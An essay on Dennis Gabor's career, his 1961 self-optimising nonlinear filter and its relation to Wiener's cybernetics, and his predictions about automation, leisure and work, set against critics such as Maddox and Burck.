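# Dennis Gabor on intelligent machines and the future of human work

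## Who Gabor was and why he wrote about automation

Dennis Gabor (1900–1979) was a Hungarian-born British engineer and physicist who invented holography, a method of recording a light wave so completely that the record can re-create it as a three-dimensional image. The invention won him the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1971. By then he had also spent more than a decade on the future of industrial civilisation, especially automation, the replacement of manual or mental human work by self-regulating machines. Gabor expected that in rich countries a small fraction of the people, working with such machines, would come to do most of the useful work, and he worried about everyone else.

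### An engineer by trade

Gabor chose engineering over physics because Hungary had only about half a dozen university chairs in physics and it would have been presumptuous to aim for one, as he recalled in *Dennis Gabor* (1971), his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation. He started at the technical university in Budapest but left in his third year because he disliked registering for military service under a reactionary government, according to the *Gabor, Dennis* entry on Encyclopedia.com. He finished his studies in Berlin, where he earned a diploma in electrical engineering in 1924 and a doctorate in 1927. For the doctorate, he built an instrument that could record the very fast voltage surges that lightning sends down power lines.

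He then joined the electrical firm Siemens & Halske, where he invented a mercury lamp. He lost the job within weeks of Hitler's rise to power. From 1934 to 1948 he worked for British Thomson-Houston, an electrical manufacturer in Rugby. Gabor told the Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans (1974), in an interview for *Die Grenzen des Wachstums*, that he had spent twenty-four years in industry. For about half his working life, then, he had worked among the kind of people who would build and install the machines he later wrote about.

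Gabor invented holography while trying to improve the electron microscope, which he had earlier missed the chance to invent. In his doctoral work he had unknowingly made a crude version of the magnetic lens that the microscope needs, but other people built the microscope first. By the 1940s electron microscopes still could not show single atoms, partly because their lenses were imperfect. At Easter 1947, on a bench at the local tennis club, Gabor thought of taking the distorted electron picture and correcting it afterwards with light.

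A photographic plate records only how strong a wave is at each point and loses its phase, meaning its position in the cycle of crests and troughs. To preserve the phase, Gabor let the waves from the object overlap on the plate with a clean reference wave. The two interfere, producing fringes that record both strength and phase. Shining a suitable wave through the developed plate then recreates the original wave. Within months he had this working with visible light, though only as hazy images of printed words. The electron version never gave a real advantage over ordinary microscopes, and its backers closed the project in 1955. Interest revived in the early 1960s, when Emmett Leith and Juris Upatnieks at the University of Michigan improved the method and made the first holograms with lasers.

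Just after the war Gabor also wrote his first papers on communication theory, which treats speech, pictures and other messages as something engineers can measure. A limit still named after him means that the shorter a signal is, the less definite its pitch can be. If σ_t is the signal's spread in time and σ_f its spread in frequency, then σ_t·σ_f ≥ 1/(4π).

He moved to Imperial College London on 1 January 1949 as a reader, one rank below professor. In 1958 the college gave him a personal chair in applied electron physics, which he held until he retired in 1967. His doctoral students there helped him build a flat television tube, a new kind of cloud chamber for timing particles, and a learning machine, which was an analogue computer that changed its own settings in response to its errors.

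### Cybernetics and automation

That last machine belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its name in *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1961), first published in 1948, and made the word from the Greek for steersman. He had worked during the war on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns.

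The central idea is feedback, in which a machine compares what it is doing with what it should be doing and uses the difference as a new input to correct itself. Wiener's example is the steering engine of a ship. The helmsman's wheel sets a position for the tiller, steam moves the tiller towards it, and the tiller shuts the steam valves as it arrives. If friction holds the tiller back, the valves stay open and more steam flows, so nobody has to calculate the load on the rudder in advance. But if the correction is too abrupt, the rudder overshoots in one direction and then the other, and the mechanism swings wildly until it breaks down.

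Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow suspected that human movement works in the same way. When a person reaches for a pencil, the nervous system keeps track of how far the hand still has to go, and the person does not will each muscle in turn. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot and oscillate as a bad steering engine does. He answered at once that some do, in a condition called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. For Wiener, this made the comparison of machines with nervous systems a testable scientific claim.

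Feedback by itself mostly replaces manual work. Computers made it possible to automate more than that. In 1940 Wiener had sent the engineer Vannevar Bush a list of requirements for a fast calculating machine. It should use electronic tubes and binary arithmetic, and store data and erase them quickly. It should also run without human intervention from the entry of the data to the final result, so every logical decision along the way had to be built into it. Computers of roughly this kind existed by the end of the decade. Wiener also saw that their inputs need not be numbers. A computer could read photocells and thermometers, switch motors on and off, and use gauges to check what the motors had done. A factory run this way would need no workers on the assembly line. In 1947 he thought that building one depended only on people's willingness to put in the kind of effort they had put into wartime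 radar.

The same features explain why people began to think about offices as well as factories. A good deal of clerical work consists of finding a record, checking it against a rule and acting on the result, and a machine with a memory and built-in decisions can do that very fast. Wiener wrote that the new machines would devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions", as the steam shovel had devalued the human arm. He thought that skilled scientists and administrators might survive the change. By his second edition, though, he mentioned machines for proving theorems in geometry and for simulating, to a limited extent, the logic of induction, which are tasks closer to a professional's work than a clerk's.

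In the early 1960s the American writer Donald Michael used the word "cybernation" for automation and computers together. Dissent's *Cybernation* quotes him defining automation as devices that take over sensing and moving, and computers as devices that take over logical and decision-making tasks. Gabor's subject includes both, as does "automation" in the wide sense.

Many of Gabor's contemporaries thought as he did. Time's *The Cybernated Generation* reported that many scientists hoped for a return to the Greek idea of leisure, with computers doing the work that slaves had done. The magazine also quoted the Chicago economist Yale Brozen, who was calmer about automation. He pointed out that the share of Americans in farming had fallen from 50% to 7% in seventy years, and said that society "uses whatever number of people it has". Much of the disagreement between Gabor and his critics is about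 whether new jobs would replace lost mental work, as they had replaced farm work.

### What he wrote, and why

Gabor dated his interest in these questions to 1958, the year he became a professor. He came to believe that there was a "serious mismatch" between society's institutions and its technology, and that inventive people should now work on social inventions first. He used "social invention" to mean an institution that people design deliberately, as an engineer designs a device. In his speech at the Nobel banquet, he gave the Nobel Foundation as an example.

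His main writings on the subject are these:

- "Electronic Inventions and their Impact on Civilisation", his inaugural lecture as professor, on 3 March 1959. He used it both to present his own electronic work and to ask what such inventions would do to society.
- *Inventing the Future* (1963), in which he set out the problems that he thought would matter most over the next fifty years and proposed a way of dealing with each.
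- *Innovations* (1970), a survey of the inventions and improvements, social ones included, that might still be to come.
- *The Mature Society* (1972), his attempt to show how a free country could stop growing without turning to dictatorship. The title is his name for a stable, prosperous society that no longer depends on growth in population or consumption.
- *Beyond the Age of Waste* (1978), a report on energy sources and technical change that he and three co-authors wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems that he had helped to found in 1968.

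The lecture reached a wider public in May 1960, when the magazine *Encounter* printed an abridged version, *Inventing the Future* (Gabor, 1960). It grew into a book of the same name, which Gabor wrote in "a year of Saturdays". The first edition was published by Secker & Warburg in London in 1963, according to the library record of the Penguin paperback, *Inventing the future* (1964). Some later writers get the date wrong. *Inventing the Future* (1971), an article in the journal *Management Decision*, gives it as 1967.

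John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence, kept a paragraph from *Innovations* in a computer file that survives in SAILDART (1986), an archive from Stanford's AI laboratory. In the paragraph, Gabor explains why his survey consists almost entirely of improvements. He thought past inventions had fulfilled most of humanity's primitive wishes, such as the wish to fly, and that the few that remained, including telepathy, the time machine and antigravity, would stay in science fiction. He does not mention a thinking machine among them. One paragraph is thin evidence, but it is consistent with Gabor being more interested in what people would do with machines than in what machines might become.

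*Beyond the Age of Waste* is a less reliable guide to Gabor's views. He had a severe stroke in the summer of 1974, after which he could neither read nor write, and the report came out four years later. It is safer to treat it as the group's work.

Gabor lectured often between books, and the titles of his lectures suggest how his interests changed. Imperial College Archives' *Dennis Gabor F.R.S* catalogue lists papers on communication theory and cybernetics from the early 1950s, a 1960 talk for the British Council of Social Service on "Leisure in a Prosperous Society", a 1962 after-dinner speech to programmers on "The Future of Computers", and "The Dangers of Automatism", which he gave at the University of California in 1967.

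Gabor's books are more cheerful than he was. According to *Gabor, Dennis*, he was a pessimist in private because he saw human behaviour as irrational. Aldous Huxley, who wrote *Brave New World*, was one of the strongest influences on him. Gabor described himself to Oltmans as a preacher of hope who, oddly, had a great fondness for cynics. Even at the Nobel banquet, he told his audience that human nature had been well suited to the climb from the cave to industrial civilisation, "but not for staying long and happily on this height".

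### The three dangers

*Inventing the Future* is about three dangers to civilisation: nuclear war, overpopulation and the Age of Leisure. The Age of Leisure is Gabor's name for a time when machines meet material needs and most people's work is no longer needed. The title comes from his view that people cannot predict the future but can invent possible futures and choose among them.

*Inventing the Future*, Joel N. Franklin's review for Caltech's magazine from about 1966, went through the answers in Gabor's book. Gabor was fairly confident that the United States and the Soviet Union would not attack each other, since each was certain of retaliation, and both were prosperous and losing interest in quarrels over political philosophy. Franklin admired the book enormously but thought this part complacent. He asked whom the United States would retaliate against if more than two countries had nuclear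 missiles and a submarine of unknown origin destroyed New York. The objection is a good one, because Gabor's answer, as Franklin reports it, depends on knowing who fired.

Gabor saw birth control as the only remedy for overpopulation, which had come from a fall in the death rate with no rise in the birth rate. He expected the world's religions to relax their opposition to it as overpopulation grew worse. Less attractively, he shared many of the views of the British eugenicists, who wanted to influence which people had children.

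Only the third danger involves machines. Gabor thought that people need work that seems important to them in order to stay mentally healthy, and that automation was about to take it away from most of them. Franklin lists two further problems from the book, the depletion of natural resources and the poverty of the less developed countries. Gabor worried least about resources, because he thought people solve technological problems most readily. He approached automation in the same way, taking it more or less for granted that the engineers would succeed. None of the five problems Franklin lists involves a machine that escapes control or outthinks its makers.

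Over the next decade Gabor came to focus on the third danger, leisure, more than the other two. He told Oltmans that in *The Mature Society* he had put the probability of a nuclear war between America and Russia in the twentieth century at zero. The book also takes a static population as its starting point, according to Kirkus Reviews (1972). In *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, his review for the *Spectator*, Maddox (1972) said the whole book was about the problems of leisure.

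## The learning machine he built and what he thought machines could do

Gabor's learning machine started as a way of avoiding a great deal of arithmetic. In "Communication Theory and Cybernetics", Gabor (1954) considered how to design the best possible filter. In engineering, a filter turns one signal into another, such as a cleaned-up version of the first or a forecast of it. In a linear filter, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Finding the best weights had been very difficult because the mathematics treated signals as continuous curves. Gabor used the sampling theorem, which lets an engineer represent a signal that has no frequencies above some limit F, without loss, as a list of its values taken every 1/(2F) seconds. This reduced the problem to a set of simultaneous linear equations, one for each weight.

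A nonlinear filter can do more because its output can also depend on products of its inputs. For example, the product x₁x₂ of two samples is zero whenever either sample is zero, and no weighted sum of the two behaves like that unless both weights are zero. The equations for the best weights are still linear, but there are far more of them. Ten samples give 10 single terms, 55 products of two and 220 products of three, including those that repeat a sample. To write the equations, the engineer also has to know how each term varies with every other.

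Gabor proposed skipping the calculation and building a filter that "in effect designs itself". It would adjust its own settings during a training period before the engineer put it to use. He thought that with different training it might recognise particular signals, perhaps including some speech sounds.

### How the machine worked

Seven years later, in *A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator which optimizes itself*, Gabor, Wilby and Woodcock (1961) described a working machine, an analogue computer with a training device attached. Analogue computers represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages.

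The computer had 18 inputs. These could be 18 past samples of a single signal, or they could come from several sources. From them it formed 94 terms, made of the inputs, their powers and their products. It multiplied each term by an adjustable coefficient and added up the results:

y = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₉₄p₉₄

Here y is the output, the p's are the terms and the a's are the coefficients. The whole calculation took about 2 milliseconds. The output is nonlinear in the inputs, since a term can be x₁x₂ or x₃², for example, but it is linear in the coefficients, which makes training much easier.

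Multiplying was the hard part for an analogue machine, and this one contained 80 multipliers of a new type. Wiener credited the invention to one of Gabor's students. Each multiplier used the attraction between two magnetic coils to press on a crystal, which turned the pressure into a voltage. The force between two coils is proportional to the product of their currents, so the voltage is too. Wiener liked the device but complained that Gabor's 1959 inaugural lecture did not give its accuracy or the range of signal strengths it could handle. The 1961 paper gave the accuracy as an error of 0.5% or less, at more than 1,000 multiplications a second.

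To train the machine, the engineers needed a recording of the input and a target recording of the desired output. They ran the input through the machine and measured the mean-square error, the average squared difference between output and target. After each run the training device changed one coefficient, and the same recording went through again. The error kept falling until the output was as close to the target as 94 terms allowed.

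The choice of target decided what the machine became:

- For a filter, the input was a noisy recording and the target was the same signal without the noise.
- For a predictor, the target was the input signal itself at a later moment.
- For a simulator, the input was whatever went into some unknown mechanism, and the target was what came out of it. The trained machine was then a model of the mechanism, and an engineer could read an approximate formula for it off the coefficients.

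### What the training could and could not find

The machine's 94 terms were too few for a complete polynomial in 18 inputs, even at degree two. A complete polynomial of degree d in n inputs has (n + d)!/(n! d!) terms. For 18 inputs, that is 190 terms at degree two (1 constant, 18 single inputs, 18 squares and 153 products of two different inputs) and 1,330 at degree three. The designers therefore had to choose which 94 terms to include before training began. With fewer inputs, the machine had room for a complete polynomial, such as one of degree two in 12 inputs (91 terms) or degree three in 6 inputs (84 terms). Training could not add a term that the designers had left out, though it could shrink the coefficient of a useless one to nearly zero.

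Within the chosen terms, the search was well behaved. Suppose the training device holds every coefficient fixed except one, a, which belongs to the term p. The output is then ap + r, where r is the sum of everything else. If t is the target and angle brackets mean an average over the recording, the mean-square error is

E(a) = ⟨(ap + r − t)²⟩ = a²⟨p²⟩ + 2a⟨p(r − t)⟩ + ⟨(r − t)²⟩

The error is a parabola in a, and three readings are enough to fix it. Say the error is 5 when a = 0, 2 when a = 1 and 3 when a = 2. The only parabola through those points is E = 2a² − 5a + 5. Its lowest point is at a = 1.25, where the error is 1.875. The device could go straight to that setting.

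It is uncertain whether the machine did this. In their abstract, Gabor and colleagues mention only a strategy that adjusts one coefficient after each run and ensures that the error falls steadily from run to run. Taken literally, that does not fit the three trial readings, since the error in the example rises from 2 to 3 on the last trial. They may not have counted the trials as runs. Either way, the parabola explains why adjusting one coefficient at a time works.

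The method also works for all 94 coefficients together. The error as a function of the coefficients is bowl-shaped, with no local minimum higher than the overall minimum, so if no change to a single coefficient reduces the error, the machine has reached the best result its terms allow. This can take a long time, because when two terms tend to rise and fall together, changing the coefficient of one shifts the best value for the other, and the device has to keep readjusting both.

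"Best" here means best for the recording. With 94 free coefficients and a short recording, the machine could fit random noise that would never recur, so Gabor and colleagues asked for a recording long enough to be representative. The machine was also too slow for speech. It took 2 milliseconds to produce each output, or about 500 outputs a second, which by the sampling theorem covers frequencies up to 250 cycles a second, while telephone speech goes up to about 3,400. To try the speech sounds he had hoped for in 1954, Gabor would have had to play them at about one-fourteenth of their normal speed.

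The 1961 paper includes a few examples from the machine's first tests. Other engineers had already debated the paper at the Institution of Electrical Engineers in December 1960 and at a meeting in Manchester, and the institution printed their *Discussion on 'A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator which optimizes itself'* (1961) straight after it. Lubbock's *A self-optimizing non-linear filter* (1961) came next in the same issue, so Gabor's group was not alone in working on such filters. "Universal" was an optimistic word for Gabor's title. A polynomial with enough terms can approximate any continuous relation between a limited range of inputs and an output, but for many relations 94 terms will not be nearly enough.

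### Wiener's machines that copy machines

The simulator interested Wiener because a machine that turns itself into a working model of another machine has in a sense become a copy of it, and people usually think that only living things make copies of themselves.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener distinguished a pictorial image, such as a statue, which looks like the original, from an operative image, which does what the original does. Wiener's method makes operative images. It starts with a "black box", a device whose insides nobody knows, and a set of "white boxes", simple devices whose structure is fully known. The aim is to combine the white boxes in proportions that make the mixture behave like the black box.

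The method feeds the same random electrical noise into all the boxes. Wiener used the noise that a current produces because its separate electrons arrive irregularly. Given long enough, such noise will come close to any input, so a device's response to it contains its response to every other input. The apparatus then multiplies the black box's output by one white box's output and averages the product over time to get that white box's coefficient.

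The reason is that Wiener chose his white boxes to be statistically independent in a particular way. The average product of any two different ones is zero, and the average square of each is one. Suppose that the black box B is really 3W₁ − 2W₂. Then

⟨BW₁⟩ = 3⟨W₁²⟩ − 2⟨W₂W₁⟩ = 3

and the measurement gives the right coefficient for W₁ whatever the other coefficients are. Gabor's machine did not have this convenience, and so it had to approach its settings by repeated runs. In exchange, it could train on recordings of the actual signals it would have to deal with. Wiener acknowledged this when he wrote that Gabor used the mean-square criterion in a more general way.

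Finally, the apparatus converts the measured coefficients into settings automatically. The bank of white boxes now behaves like the black box, though its internal structure may be quite different. If a second bank then copies this one, it will match the first in structure as well as behavior. Wiener pointed out that small copying errors would pass from one copy to the next, giving machines something like the heredity and variation that natural selection requires.

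Philosophers and biochemists told Wiener that the analogy was superficial, because living matter is organised right down to its molecules and genes copy themselves by a template. Wiener agreed that the details differ, and claimed only that the processes are parallel and that one might help explain the other. That is a fair defence, but "reproduction" is still a strong word, because somebody has to supply a second bank of working white boxes and the first machine only determines its settings. Wiener compared this with the way a gene draws its copies out of the surrounding chemicals, but amino acids are much simpler raw materials than finished circuits.

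Wiener first set this out in a chapter of *Cybernetics*. He cites Gabor's inaugural lecture twice, describes the methods as developed "partly by me and partly by" Gabor, and calls the two approaches "essentially similar", but this does not show that the lecture inspired the chapter, as some accounts claim. Wiener's own approach was older than the lecture. *A Theory of Nonlinear Systems* (Bose, 1956), a report based on Bose's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described Wiener's theory three years before Gabor spoke, and Wiener published a book on it in 1958. Wiener credited the mathematician John von Neumann with the question of whether a machine can be complicated enough to reproduce itself at all.

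Gabor had proposed his learning filter in 1954, before any of these, so it would be equally wrong to treat his machine as an application of Wiener's book. The lecture gave Wiener a good multiplier and a second method close to his own. It may have encouraged him to write the chapter, but he does not say so. In *God and Golem* he also praised Gabor's approach as less rigid than his own and therefore more likely to resemble the way living things reproduce.

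### Which kinds of thinking Gabor expected from machines

Gabor mostly discussed machine thought in terms of particular tasks. In 1954 the task was recognising signals. By 1961 his machine could remove noise, predict a signal and imitate an unknown mechanism. Previously, a skilled mathematician had to design a device for each of these tasks. *Inventing the Future* presents computers as an aid to people trying to work out what might happen next.

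He also expected automation to take over most people's work, including much of their mental work. For that to happen, it would be enough for machines to do jobs like a clerk's as well as people do and more cheaply, even if they couldn't do a job like Gabor's.

Gabor never clearly predicts that machines will surpass people in general thinking, nor does he clearly rule it out, so no date for it can be attributed to him. The fifty-year horizon in *Inventing the Future* applied to war, overpopulation and leisure.

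Some of Gabor's contemporaries were more willing to make predictions. Wiener reported that his friends who played chess well expected machines to reach master level within ten to twenty-five years. He also described Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM, which improved by examining its past games. After a day or so, it beat Samuel fairly consistently, until Samuel, who was no expert, got better at the game. By the early 1960s, then, a machine had already outplayed its maker at one narrow task, and anyone writing about the future of computers could have asked how far this would go.

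The plainest limit Gabor set on computers was on prediction. In a passage from his book quoted in the blog post *Invent the Future*, he wrote that rational thinking cannot predict the future, even with the help of "any conceivable electronic computors". He wrote that it can only map the possibilities as they look today, and that new inventions keep adding to them.

This is consistent with the predicting machine he had built. The machine relied on a recording representative of what would come later, and no record of the past contains the effects of an invention not yet made. The same limit applies to people, with or without computers, so it is not evidence that Gabor thought machines were inferior.

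### "Rational but not logical"

In the same passage Gabor wrote that the mental processes of invention are still mysterious, and that they are "rational but not logical, that is to say, not deductive". In a deduction the conclusion follows from the premises by fixed rules, whereas an inventor has reasons that do not determine the result. For example, Gabor could not have deduced holography from the faults of electron lenses, but once he had thought of it he could show from ordinary physics why it should work.

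Even if machines follow logic and invention is not logical, machines might still be able to invent unless they can only deduce. Gabor does not state that premise in the passage, and it would have been a strange one for him to hold, because his own learning machine found its coefficients by trial, from examples, rather than by deduction from first principles.

One could reasonably reply that the machine searched only among settings of a formula that people had written for it. It could not introduce a ninety-fifth term or decide that a different target would be more useful. Choosing the formula looks much more like invention than adjusting it does. On this view, the important distinction is between improving something within a given framework and coming up with the framework. How firm that distinction is depends on how much a designer must foresee. Wiener thought Samuel had built his program's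 intelligence into it in only one sense, because Samuel would have had no trouble beating the program if he had foreseen all its habits.

In its summary of Gabor's book, the 1971 article in *Management Decision* describes how people will shape their world as a matter of free human choice and "not the business of machines". That sentence is about who ought to choose the future and has no bearing on what a machine could think of. It also excludes scientists and psychologists, leaving the task to humanists, poets and writers, and Gabor obviously did not believe that scientists were unable to invent. His remark on invention is best read as a description of how people invent, with the word "still" allowing that someone might explain the process later.

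## What happens to people when machines do the mental work

Gabor's fear about leisure required only machines that could do most routine work. Step by step, his argument goes like this:

1. Machines allow each worker to produce far more.
2. Rich countries soon have nearly all the goods they want, so they need fewer workers.
3. The remaining work calls for unusual ability, so only a minority can do it.
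4. The majority live comfortably but no longer have a useful role.
5. People who have security without effort get bored, and boredom leads to disorder.

At the start of *Inventing the Future*, Gabor wrote that people would know what to do if nuclear war or overpopulation struck, but that the Age of Leisure would "find man psychologically unprepared". *The Elusive Leisure Society* (Veal, 2009), a survey of writing about a coming society of leisure, quotes the passage. Gabor thought there had been small earthly paradises before, such as Samoa, Burma and Bali, where people worked little and were satisfied with what they had, but that a country where the work of a small minority was "sufficient to keep the majority in idle luxury" would be new. He expected this within one generation in the West and the Soviet Union.

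### Would most people be out of work?

Higher productivity does not create leisure by itself. If p is output per hour and H is the total number of hours a country works, then its output is

Y = pH

When p doubles, the country can keep Y the same and halve H, or keep H the same and double Y. Gabor therefore needed people to stop wanting more goods. In *The Mature Society* he asserted that advanced countries such as the United States had nearly reached this point. Maddox thought that was probably quite wrong. The gap between rich and poor had narrowed, he wrote, but the differences that remained might be more visible than before and more galling to people at the bottom. If people want what their neighbours have, making everyone richer won't satisfy them.

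American experience up to then supported Maddox. Veal quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who pointed out in 1967 that the average working week in American industry had hardly changed in thirty years, while weekly earnings had nearly doubled after inflation. Americans had bought more goods instead of working less. Galbraith blamed some of this on advertising and built-in obsolescence, and he thought many people would otherwise have chosen more free time. That supports Gabor a little, since it means some of the demand for goods was artificial.

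Gabor wrote that the most industrialised countries, especially the United States, would already have leisure if not for certain "defence mechanisms": military spending, material waste and Parkinson's Law, the rule that work expands to fill the time available. In his view, society was behaving as if it saw the Age of Leisure coming and "did not like the look of it". This explanation makes his claim very hard to test, because a fall in working hours would support it and the lack of one could be put down to society defending itself. A test would need an independent way of telling wasted hours from useful ones.

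Gilbert Burck, writing in *Fortune* in 1970, had a simpler explanation. He argued that people use the time they save in making goods to provide services, where productivity is much harder to raise. He projected that the American labour force would grow by 20 million between 1968 and 1980, and that 17 million of those workers would go into services, 6 million in government and 11 million in private firms. Veal judges that Burck, if anything, underestimated the growth of services.

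According to an essay in The American Interest, an American government commission also rejected the idea that automation was about to transform the economy. In 1966 the commission surveyed the country's 36 largest industries and concluded that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. Unemployment soon fell to 3.4%, in large part because of the Vietnam War, so Gabor could have cited the figure as an example of military spending holding back leisure. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who sat on the commission, thought full employment didn't require war as long as governments were willing to tax and spend.

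Gabor's one generation ended around 1990. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether working hours were rising or falling, but neither side described a country where a small minority supported everyone else. Juliet Schor argued in 1991 that American hours had risen since the war, and Jonathan Gershuny argued in 1992 that the long decline in industrial countries was continuing.

Even if the total hours of work fell sharply, most people would not have to be idle, because everyone could work a shorter week. The writer Margerison, who supported Gabor's analysis in 1967, wanted governments to shorten the week so that the shrinking demand for labour would be shared fairly. Sharing fails only if most people can't do the work that remains. Gabor did not say who the working minority would be in the passage about idle luxury. But he told Oltmans, in an interview that also appeared in Spanish in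 *Debate sobre el crecimiento* (Oltmans, 1975), that the 5% of people at the top of the intellectual scale move the world forward. If only they can do the remaining work, shorter hours will not spread it to anyone else.

Later evidence does not fit this very well, because plenty of the work that machines left to people, or created for them, needed no rare ability. The economist David Autor, whom The American Interest cites, found that wage gains in the United States had gone disproportionately to the most and least skilled workers, while those in the middle, whose jobs were easier to automate, lost ground. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that in its first four decades the personal computer had created 16 million more jobs than it destroyed, with new work for call centre operators as well as financial analysts.

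By 1972 Gabor was using a less dramatic number. Maddox reports that the society described in *The Mature Society* would have to provide jobs for nearly 30% of the labour force, who would otherwise be unemployed. Unemployment on that scale would be a disaster for any government, but about 70% of workers would still have ordinary jobs, far more than a small minority. Gabor may have become more cautious since 1963, or he may have meant the 30% as a stage on the way to higher unemployment. Maddox thought Gabor's plans for retraining these people were sensible, but he doubted that the problem was as close as Gabor implied.

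Gabor also argued that growth would have to stop one day, whether or not people still wanted more. He told Oltmans that economists had reacted violently to *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, because they knew no way of running a free society except by continuous growth. This partly answers Maddox, but it changes the subject to scarcity. A country that stops growing because it runs short of oil and copper may well need more labour to get by.

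### Income and standing

Many people who worried about automation in these years were concerned about pay. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that automatic machines would compete with workers as slave labour does, and that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". In 1964 a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists wrote to President Johnson asking for a guaranteed national income, among other things.

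Gabor assumed that rich countries would solve this problem. The idle majority in *Inventing the Future* live in luxury, and Kirkus Reviews quotes his later book's description of a society that is "classless, democratic, and uniformly rich". He worried about income mainly during the transition. He told Oltmans that slower growth had already made the class struggle worse in the three countries where he lived, the United States, England and Italy, because one group could now gain only what another lost. In *Technology and society in the last quarter of the twentieth century* (Gabor, 1973), he called the coming decades a race between improving technology and worsening labour relations. He wanted governments to prepare early for a gradual change. According to a television listing on TheTVDB, he also warned that leisure could threaten society as much as the atom bomb if it came too early.

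His deeper concern was standing and purpose. He told Oltmans that professionals can raise their position and their reputation among their peers throughout their lives. A factory worker starts at sixteen or eighteen and gets the same wage until he leaves. He can only hope that economic growth or his union will bring him a larger slice of a larger cake. Growth had given workers a sense of progress that their jobs did not, and Gabor saw that they would lose that sense when growth ended.

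This is perceptive, but it weakens the rest of his argument. If a factory job gives a man nothing but his wage, he apparently loses very little when he gets the wage without the job. Gabor needs ordinary work to provide something more, such as company, a routine or the knowledge that other people depend on it. Only some jobs do. Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union, mostly welcomed automation because it promised to get rid of the dirtiest and most tedious jobs. But according to The American Interest, even Reuther doubted that Americans were ready to use their leisure intelligently, so Gabor's worry was more than a professor's prejudice about workers.

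### Does idleness lead to disorder?

Gabor feared that total security "will create unbearable boredom and bring out the worst in Irrational Man" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). In his Nobel *Banquet speech* (Gabor, 1972), he said that civilisation needed wise social institutions to protect it from "the fighting animal in man". When Oltmans asked whether people need excitement as much as their daily bread, Gabor said he was afraid so. He hoped only that a free society could keep its struggles at a level people could live with.

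Gabor thought the trouble had already started. *The Mature Society* begins with rebellious students, absenteeism among industrial workers, drugs and violent crime, which he took as signs that education and prosperity do not bring enlightenment. Maddox called the list old-fashioned and idiosyncratic. It is also poor evidence about leisure, because hardly any of these people were living in the permanent, secure idleness that worried Gabor. The absentees had jobs, and the students had degrees to finish and, in America, a war to protest against.

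Gabor's own examples of Samoa, Burma and Bali count against the simplest version of his claim, since people there worked little and were content. He could explain the difference in two ways. In parts of *Inventing the Future* he blamed Western habits, which he called "object-mindedness and work addiction", while elsewhere, as in the banquet speech, he blamed human nature. If the problem is habit, it should fade as children grow up without expecting to need a job, and schools can speed this up, but if it is human nature, every generation will have it. Gabor's remedies make sense only if both explanations are partly true.

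Gabor told Oltmans that 95% of television viewers are satisfied with watching violence and only 5% try to imitate it. These figures look like guesses, but if they are roughly right, entertainment would keep most of the idle majority harmless, if not happy, and the threat of disorder would come from a small group.

The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were more hopeful. They suggested in 1967 that people could get many of the benefits of work from other activities, as long as society organised them. They imagined 70 or 80% of people becoming "gentlemen" who devoted themselves to sport, chess, music, languages or science. They also worried about alienation, and their forecast was no better tested than Gabor's. Gabor had little faith in pastimes. He wrote that playing with one's children would not fill an adult's life, and he disliked the idea of people nervously filling their spare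 time with do-it-yourself hobbies that imitate work. He was usually sceptical about the wisdom of the East, but he hoped the West might find something there better than "alcohol or opium".

### Gabor's remedies

Gabor's main remedy was to keep work even after the economy stopped needing it. Kirkus Reviews describes this as divorcing work, with its moral benefits, from production. People would still make an effort and face some hardship, and so they would keep a role. Most of the new jobs would be in a much larger service sector. Gabor wanted a good deal of retraining and a move of many business tycoons and public officials into schools.

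It isn't obvious how this differs from Parkinson's Law. In 1963 Gabor treated hours of useless work as a symptom of a society avoiding its problem, but in 1972 he proposed creating work because people needed it. The best answer is that an extra teacher helps pupils, whereas an extra clerk circulating memos may help nobody. But if people want more services, then by Burck's argument someone will hire workers to provide them and the crisis will never come. Gabor's plan therefore matters most for valuable services that nobody pays enough for. He seems to have had these in mind, since Maddox reports his complaint that constant union pressure for higher pay was preventing necessary spending on schools and other public services.

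Maddox also pointed to the large supply of useful work in rescuing poor countries, a task Gabor accepted that rich countries must take on but set aside. Maddox asked whether a society in need of perpetual challenge could ever have had a greater one. The Kirkus reviewer made a similar complaint. Gabor had given a kind of answer in 1963, when he wrote that intellectuals "take refuge in the problems of backward countries" instead of facing the Age of Leisure at home. That explains his impatience, but Maddox has the better argument, because helping poor countries is difficult, important and nowhere near finished, which is what Gabor wanted work to be. Like teaching, it would not suit everyone whom a machine had replaced.

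Gabor wanted education to deal with boredom by changing what people could enjoy. His ideal in *Inventing the Future* was "Mozartian man", who creates out of enthusiasm for life and doesn't need misery to drive him. Gabor wrote that Mozart had a short, hard life, but that his work came entirely from his "innate rich and happy nature", not from his sufferings. If that nature is innate, though, a school can't teach it. By *The Mature Society*, Gabor had shifted his emphasis to difficulty. According to Maddox, he held that intellectual work is hard and even painful, that students must experience this, and that soft teaching bores the bright ones. His model was the nineteenth-century British public school, an expensive private school known for discipline and competition. Maddox sympathised with some of this but thought it unjust to the many teachers who were trying to provide for students with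 different interests.

Gabor proposed an ethical quotient, or EQ, to counter disorder. It would measure character as the intelligence quotient (IQ) measures ability, and society would use both. According to Kirkus Reviews, Gabor wanted to use social engineering to weed out potential misfits, troublemakers and "power addicts". So the EQ was partly a protection against the bored and violent, and partly a way to keep clever people of bad character out of important positions.

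Maddox dismissed the idea of testing character as "an Eysenckian nonsense", after Hans Eysenck, a London psychologist known for measuring intelligence and personality. He gave no argument, but there are good reasons to agree with him. Intelligence tests use problems with agreed right answers, and people can't score well by pretending to be clever. In a test of character, though, a power addict can often see which answer will look good and has a strong reason to give it.

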